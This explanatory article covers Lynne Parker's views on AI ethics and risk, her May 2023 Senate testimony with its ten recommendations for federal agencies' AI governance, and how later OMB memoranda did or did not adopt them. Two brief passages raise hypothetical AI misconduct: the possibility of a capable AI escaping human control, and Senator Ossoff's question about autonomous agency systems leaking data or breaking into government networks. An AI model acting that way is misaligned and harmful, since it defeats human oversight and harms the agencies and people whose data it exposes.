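At Roane State in March 2024, Parker made a firmer claim about the limits of AI. "Human ethics and morals, and our decision-making processes are something AI cannot replace," she said (Biefeldt, 2024, *What will the East Tennessee workforce look like in 2030?*). According to Biefeldt, she also thought AI could complete defined, repetitive tasks but failed when it had to make a moral or ethical decision.

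This could be a claim about what AI can do or about what people should let it do. The claim about ability is weaker. A language model can weigh the considerations in a moral problem and recommend an answer, whether or not it understands them as a person would. Claims about what AI cannot do have also become outdated. In January 2023, Mark Finlayson of Florida International University wrote in The Conversation that language models could not do relatively simple maths, but the leading models now can.

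The claim about delegation would hold even if AI became good at ethics. If a model decided medical benefit claims as accurately as an experienced official, a rejected claimant would still have good reason to want a person who could hear an appeal, explain the decision and answer for it if it was wrong. Eloundou and colleagues found the same distinction when rating tasks. Their human raters and GPT-4 both tended to get "stuck" on work such as counselling, where an LLM might help but rules or norms call for human judgement or empathy.

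Parker's remark is more convincing as a claim about delegation, which fits her long-standing view that rules should depend on how people use AI. But if AI came to make some decisions more fairly or accurately than people do, keeping a person in charge would mean accepting some worse decisions for the sake of accountability. She does not seem to have discussed this drawback at Roane State.

### What she said about catastrophic risk

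Parker's fullest reported remarks on the dangers of AI came on 19 July 2023, on a panel at Oak Ridge High School before a documentary about Robert Oppenheimer. Oak Ridge had enriched uranium for the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, and one student on the panel called AI "the new atomic bomb". According to The Courier News' *Students and experts discuss Oppenheimer and AI* (2023), Parker said that people, and especially governments, could use AI to spread false information, crush political dissent and watch large groups of people. But she thought much of the public conversation was "scared", and that fear could lead people to overlook benefits such as help with access to housing. She thought regulation should maximise the benefits as well as minimise the harm.

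In Farragut that November, she gave a similar list, which included discrimination, scams, loss of privacy, mass surveillance and people who want to hold on to power, according to KnoxTNToday. Some of these harms could be enormous, since a government that used AI to suppress all opposition might be very hard to remove. In nearly every case, though, the danger came from people misusing AI or building it badly. The press reports of her talks do not mention that a highly capable AI system might escape human control, a possibility many AI researchers were debating publicly in 2023.

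She may well have discussed it elsewhere. In a lecture to about 125 people in Oak Ridge while she directed the initiative, Parker discussed whether countries would have AI armies and how to make sure that AI "does not lead to a dystopian future", according to the abstract published by Friends of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. She also speculated about the limits of what AI could achieve. The organisers did not videotape the lecture, and the abstract lists her questions but not her answers. The League of Women Voters of Oak Ridge's notice for her lunchtime talk in December 2023, *Artificial Intelligence Policy and Societal Implications* (2023), gives only the title and her biography. Parker clearly took the misuse of AI by governments seriously, but it remains unknown how likely she thought a catastrophe was.

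## The May 2023 Senate testimony and what became of its ten recommendations

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most powerful AI models, according to Akin Gump's *Summary of the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law* (2023). The same day, Parker testified to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee about the government's own use of AI. Sharan Sawlani wrote for the trade association SIIA that most eyes were on Altman. Parker's ten recommendations would have affected AI companies only indirectly, through what agencies asked for when they bought AI.

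### Late guidance and nobody in charge

Parker (2023) began *Testimony of Lynne E. Parker* with the AI use case inventories that agencies publish under Executive Order 13960. Twenty departments and agencies had compiled one by 10 May 2023. Their uses of AI ranged from answering customers' questions to controlling entry to sensitive buildings, and she thought this variety made it hard to write one policy for all of them.

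Agencies also lacked government-wide guidance on AI. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required the White House budget office to write it, but more than two years later the office had not done so. Parker said the delay was slowing the responsible adoption of AI. Twelve days before the hearing, the White House had announced that a draft would appear that summer.

No one coordinated how agencies used AI, either. A centre at the General Services Administration, which provides shared services to other agencies, helped them adopt AI, but neither that centre nor Parker's former office, the NAIIO, was responsible for leading agencies in governing it. Parker told the committee that agencies had no "single responsible person" for AI, as quoted in Nextgov's *Tech experts say federal government needs more AI leadership positions at agencies*. The health and defence departments had appointed chief AI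 officers, but other agencies had not yet even named the contacts required by the 2020 order.

Another witness, Stanford law professor Daniel Ho, had evidence that agencies often ignored such requirements. In *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector*, Ho (2023) reported that 88% of agencies had failed to submit the plans for regulating AI that the budget office requested in 2020. He had also found that agencies published their inventories inconsistently. His findings support Parker's complaint about leadership but suggest a weakness in her remedy, since several of her recommendations were further requirements for the same agencies.

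### The ten recommendations

Parker's first two recommendations concerned rules for agencies' use of AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, as Congress had directed. Parker wanted Congress to make agencies apply it to every use of AI, from design and purchase to daily operation. Agencies could start immediately, without waiting for the budget office's guidance. She also wanted the budget office to prioritize that guidance, devote enough resources to it, and make it practical for agencies with very different work.

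The next four concerned organisation:

- Every agency, department and bureau should publish an AI strategy covering both research and everyday operations, and update it regularly, for example every three years.
- Every agency should have a Chief AI Officer with the resources to oversee the strategy and coordinate the agency's use of AI. An existing technology or data chief could hold the post.
- These officers should form a council, led jointly by the budget office and the NAIIO.
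- The council should study the inventories and find "dozens of key agency processes" that AI could transform.

Parker proposed joint leadership because the budget office oversees agencies' spending and performance, while OSTP had the expertise in AI and the contacts outside government.

Her seventh recommendation was for Congress to add AI innovation funds to agencies' annual budgets. She did not suggest an amount.

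The last three recommendations concerned people. Parker wanted the government's personnel office to finish creating an "occupational series" for AI, a standard job category that would help agencies recognise qualified applicants. Congress had ordered this in 2020, and Ho told the committee that a required report on it was ten months late. Parker also wanted a national framework describing AI jobs and the skills each one needs, modelled on one that had existed for cybersecurity since 2017.

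Finally, she asked Congress to authorise and fund the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which would give researchers and students shared computing power, data and software. Parker had helped design it as co-chair of the task force that published a plan for it in January 2023. She argued that it would broaden the supply of AI talent and that some of those people would probably choose to work for the government. The gain for government might have been small, given figures Ho cited showing that 65% of people with new AI doctorates went into industry and less than 2% into government.

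### A chatbot and a benefits decision

Suppose an agency runs a chatbot that tells people its opening hours and which form they need. The agency also uses a model that recommends whether to stop someone's disability payments. Under Parker's scheme, the agency would list both systems in its inventory, and the Chief AI Officer would oversee them. Staff would then use the NIST framework to work out what could go wrong with each, whom it would hurt and how badly.

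The chatbot might send someone to the wrong form. The agency could test the chatbot's answers, tell users they are dealing with a machine and give them a telephone number. The benefits model could wrongly take away a person's income, so it would need much stronger safeguards. According to Akin Gump's summary, which paraphrases the witnesses, Parker told Senator Jacky Rosen that agencies should turn to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights once they had used the NIST framework to identify a high risk. For the benefits model, that would mean checking for discrimination, telling claimants about the model, explaining its recommendation and letting them reach a person who could correct it.

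Assessing each use separately, as Parker advised, avoids judging a system by its type. If the chatbot wrongly told a disabled man that he did not qualify, he might never apply and so would have no decision to appeal. AI can also help with benefits cases without making the decision. Ho described a Social Security Administration pilot that used AI to group similar disability appeals so that staff could learn one complex area of law at a time. The agency reported that cases took 12% less time to process.

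### What the senators asked

"We desperately need to work on getting more expertise into government," Parker said, according to MeriTalk. She suggested bringing in people from universities and industry through the Presidential Innovation Fellows programme and the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which allows temporary staff exchanges like the one that had taken her to the White House. Experts from industry would need a route other than the Act, which covers universities, non-profits and other governments but not companies, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Benefits, Challenges and Potential of Federal Public-Private Talent Exchanges*.

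Senator Maggie Hassan asked about Parker's old job as director of the NAIIO, which had been vacant since Parker left in August 2022. Parker replied that having a director was imperative, according to the Nashua Telegraph's *Hassan questions artificial intelligence leaders on the government's role* (2023). Parker also wanted the NAIIO to help lead the new council, but an office that had gone nine months without a director would have struggled to lead two dozen or more agencies.

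When Senator Jon Ossoff asked which government functions should be off limits to AI, Parker named launching nuclear weapons. He also asked whether autonomous systems inside agencies could become insider threats by leaking information or breaking into government networks. She doubted that general AI systems with that ability existed yet. Her view was reasonable in 2023, but her ten recommendations included no specific plan for when such systems would exist.

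### Where the other witnesses differed

At the end of the hearing, the committee's chairman, Gary Peters, asked each witness what Congress should do first. Parker chose Chief AI Officers and their council, while Ho, who had written that "Government cannot govern AI if it does not understand AI," chose technical staff. Ho also wanted Chief AI Officers and Parker also wanted experts, but they disagreed about what was holding agencies back. A Chief AI Officer could publish a strategy without technical staff but might be unable to tell whether a supplier's model worked, and staff who spotted a bad system might need a senior official's support to stop it. Parker's proposal was a sensible first step because so many agencies had ignored earlier orders, and because an agency can appoint one official much faster than it can recruit a team.

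Richard Eppink, a lawyer with the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho, wanted Congress to include the people affected by AI decisions in the process. He represented people with developmental and intellectual disabilities whose support Idaho's Medicaid programme had cut, according to Gibson Dunn's *Oversight of AI* (2023). When he asked how the state had calculated the cuts, the state told him the system was a trade secret. He sued, found that the system relied on bad data, and won a ruling that the system was unconstitutional. A decade later he was still in court over his clients' right to due process.

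His case exposes two gaps in Parker's scheme. Her proposals dealt with federal agencies, so they would not have covered Idaho. The system was also an Excel spreadsheet, and Parker told Ossoff that she thought of AI as systems that typically learn and change their behaviour over time. A fixed formula can cut someone's support just as wrongly, but it might never appear in an AI inventory. Even when a system is listed, claimants cannot learn why it rejected them from an entry that only records its existence. Eppink wanted transparency requirements to apply before a system starts, while it runs and after it ends.

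Senator Rand Paul, the committee's senior Republican, was more worried about the government's power than its competence. According to WUKY (2023), he said federal agencies were already paying to monitor and censor lawful speech, and that AI would make this easier and "harder to detect". Jacob Siegel, a writer who had served in Afghanistan, agreed that the government should not use AI to restrict speech at home, and feared software that would suppress posts before anyone published them. He also recalled that the military had built huge databases in Afghanistan, but that its success against the Taliban was illusory, partly because it was measuring the wrong things.

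Parker's testimony repeatedly called for agencies to protect privacy and civil liberties, but her recommendations would mainly help them use AI well. A careful risk assessment and a capable Chief AI Officer could make an agency's monitoring of lawful speech more effective, even if the agency should not be doing it at all. Preventing it would take a ban, which none of the ten recommendations included. Paul's objection would not apply to most uses in the inventories, such as predicting hurricanes, and Parker's approach suited those better than a general restriction would have.

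### What the government did next

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required agencies to appoint Chief AI Officers and provided for a council on their use of AI. The Office of Management and Budget published its draft guidance on 1 November, later than promised, and received 208 public comments, according to its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). The final version, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), came out in March 2024. It gave agencies 60 days to name their officers and established minimum safeguards for AI that affects people's rights or safety.

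President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the budget office replaced Young's memorandum that April. Vought, who was again the office's director, kept the Chief AI Officers, the inventories and a set of minimum safeguards in the new memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The White House described the new policy as a fundamental change of direction, according to IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*, while Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* stressed how much had survived. Brookings was closer to the truth about the proposals Parker had made. The new memorandum was still current policy in May 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *OMB Memo M-25-21*.

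| Recommendation | Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Require the NIST framework | Partly adopted | Agencies must identify high-impact uses and apply safeguards to them, but Vought did not require the framework itself |
| 2. Budget office guidance | Adopted | Issued in March 2024, replaced in April 2025 |
| 3. Agency AI strategies | Partly adopted | Required only of the largest agencies, with no schedule for updates |
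| 4. Chief AI Officers | Adopted | Required since 2024 and kept in 2025 |
| 5. Council of these officers | Partly adopted | The budget office leads it alone |
| 6. Review of the inventories | Partly adopted | The inventories continue and the council promotes good examples, but it need not choose processes to transform |
| 7. Innovation funds | Unknown | |
| 8. Occupational series | Unknown | Already late in May 2023 |
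| 9. AI education framework | Unknown | |
| 10. NAIRR funding | Unknown | |

"Unknown" does not mean that the government rejected or ignored a proposal. The known results all concern rules and organisation, which the White House could largely change on its own, while innovation funds and the NAIRR needed money from Congress.

Parker's testimony may have helped, but there is no good evidence that it caused any of these changes. The law already required the budget office to write guidance. The government's AI advisory committee had recommended Chief AI Officers before the hearing, as Ho noted in testimony.

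Parker had also asked Congress to create the Chief AI Officers, but the government created them by executive action. This was faster, but a later president could abolish the posts without a vote in Congress, and the council will expire in April 2030 unless the budget office extends it. The inventories are more secure because Congress wrote them into law in 2022.

Vought's safeguards resemble the scheme in the chatbot example. He presumed that AI is "high-impact" if it is a principal basis for decisions about who gets or keeps federal benefits. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its effects, and someone who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators, keep people overseeing it and, where appropriate, let claimants appeal to a person. These requirements might apply to a chatbot that controls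 whether people can apply for benefits, but normally would not apply to one that only gives opening hours.

An agency could argue that the safeguards don't cover its benefits model because an official makes the final decision and the model's output is not the "principal basis" for it, even if the official nearly always agrees with the model. A Chief AI Officer may also waive a safeguard that would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", though the agency must normally publish a summary of the reasons. The same officer is supposed to promote AI within the agency. Parker's proposal carried a similar risk, since it made one person responsible for both adopting AI and governing it.

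The policy only partly addresses Paul's and Siegel's concerns. Vought's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes AI that blocks protected speech or limits its reach. Such AI is subject to safeguards but not banned, and the safeguards do not apply to intelligence agencies.

### Parker's return to the White House

When Vought's memorandum came out, Parker had been OSTP's principal deputy director, its second-ranking official, since January 2025. The White House (2025) said the budget office had revised the policy in coordination with OSTP, but its announcement did not describe her role. In the announcement, she welcomed the memorandum and a companion one on buying AI as "much needed guidance" that would remove "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions".

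In 2023 she had mainly complained of too little guidance, and almost every time she called for faster adoption she also called for protecting civil rights. Her emphasis had noticeably changed, but a short quotation in a government press release is weak evidence that she had changed her mind. She had opposed onerous rules for simple uses in 2023 too, and the new policy kept much of the structure she had asked for. However, she had wanted OSTP to jointly lead the council, and it became an ordinary member instead.

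Parker announced in August 2025 that she was leaving to return to retirement in Tennessee, MeriTalk reported. The largest agencies had until the end of September to publish their AI strategies, and agencies had until April 2026 to put the safeguards for high-impact AI in place.
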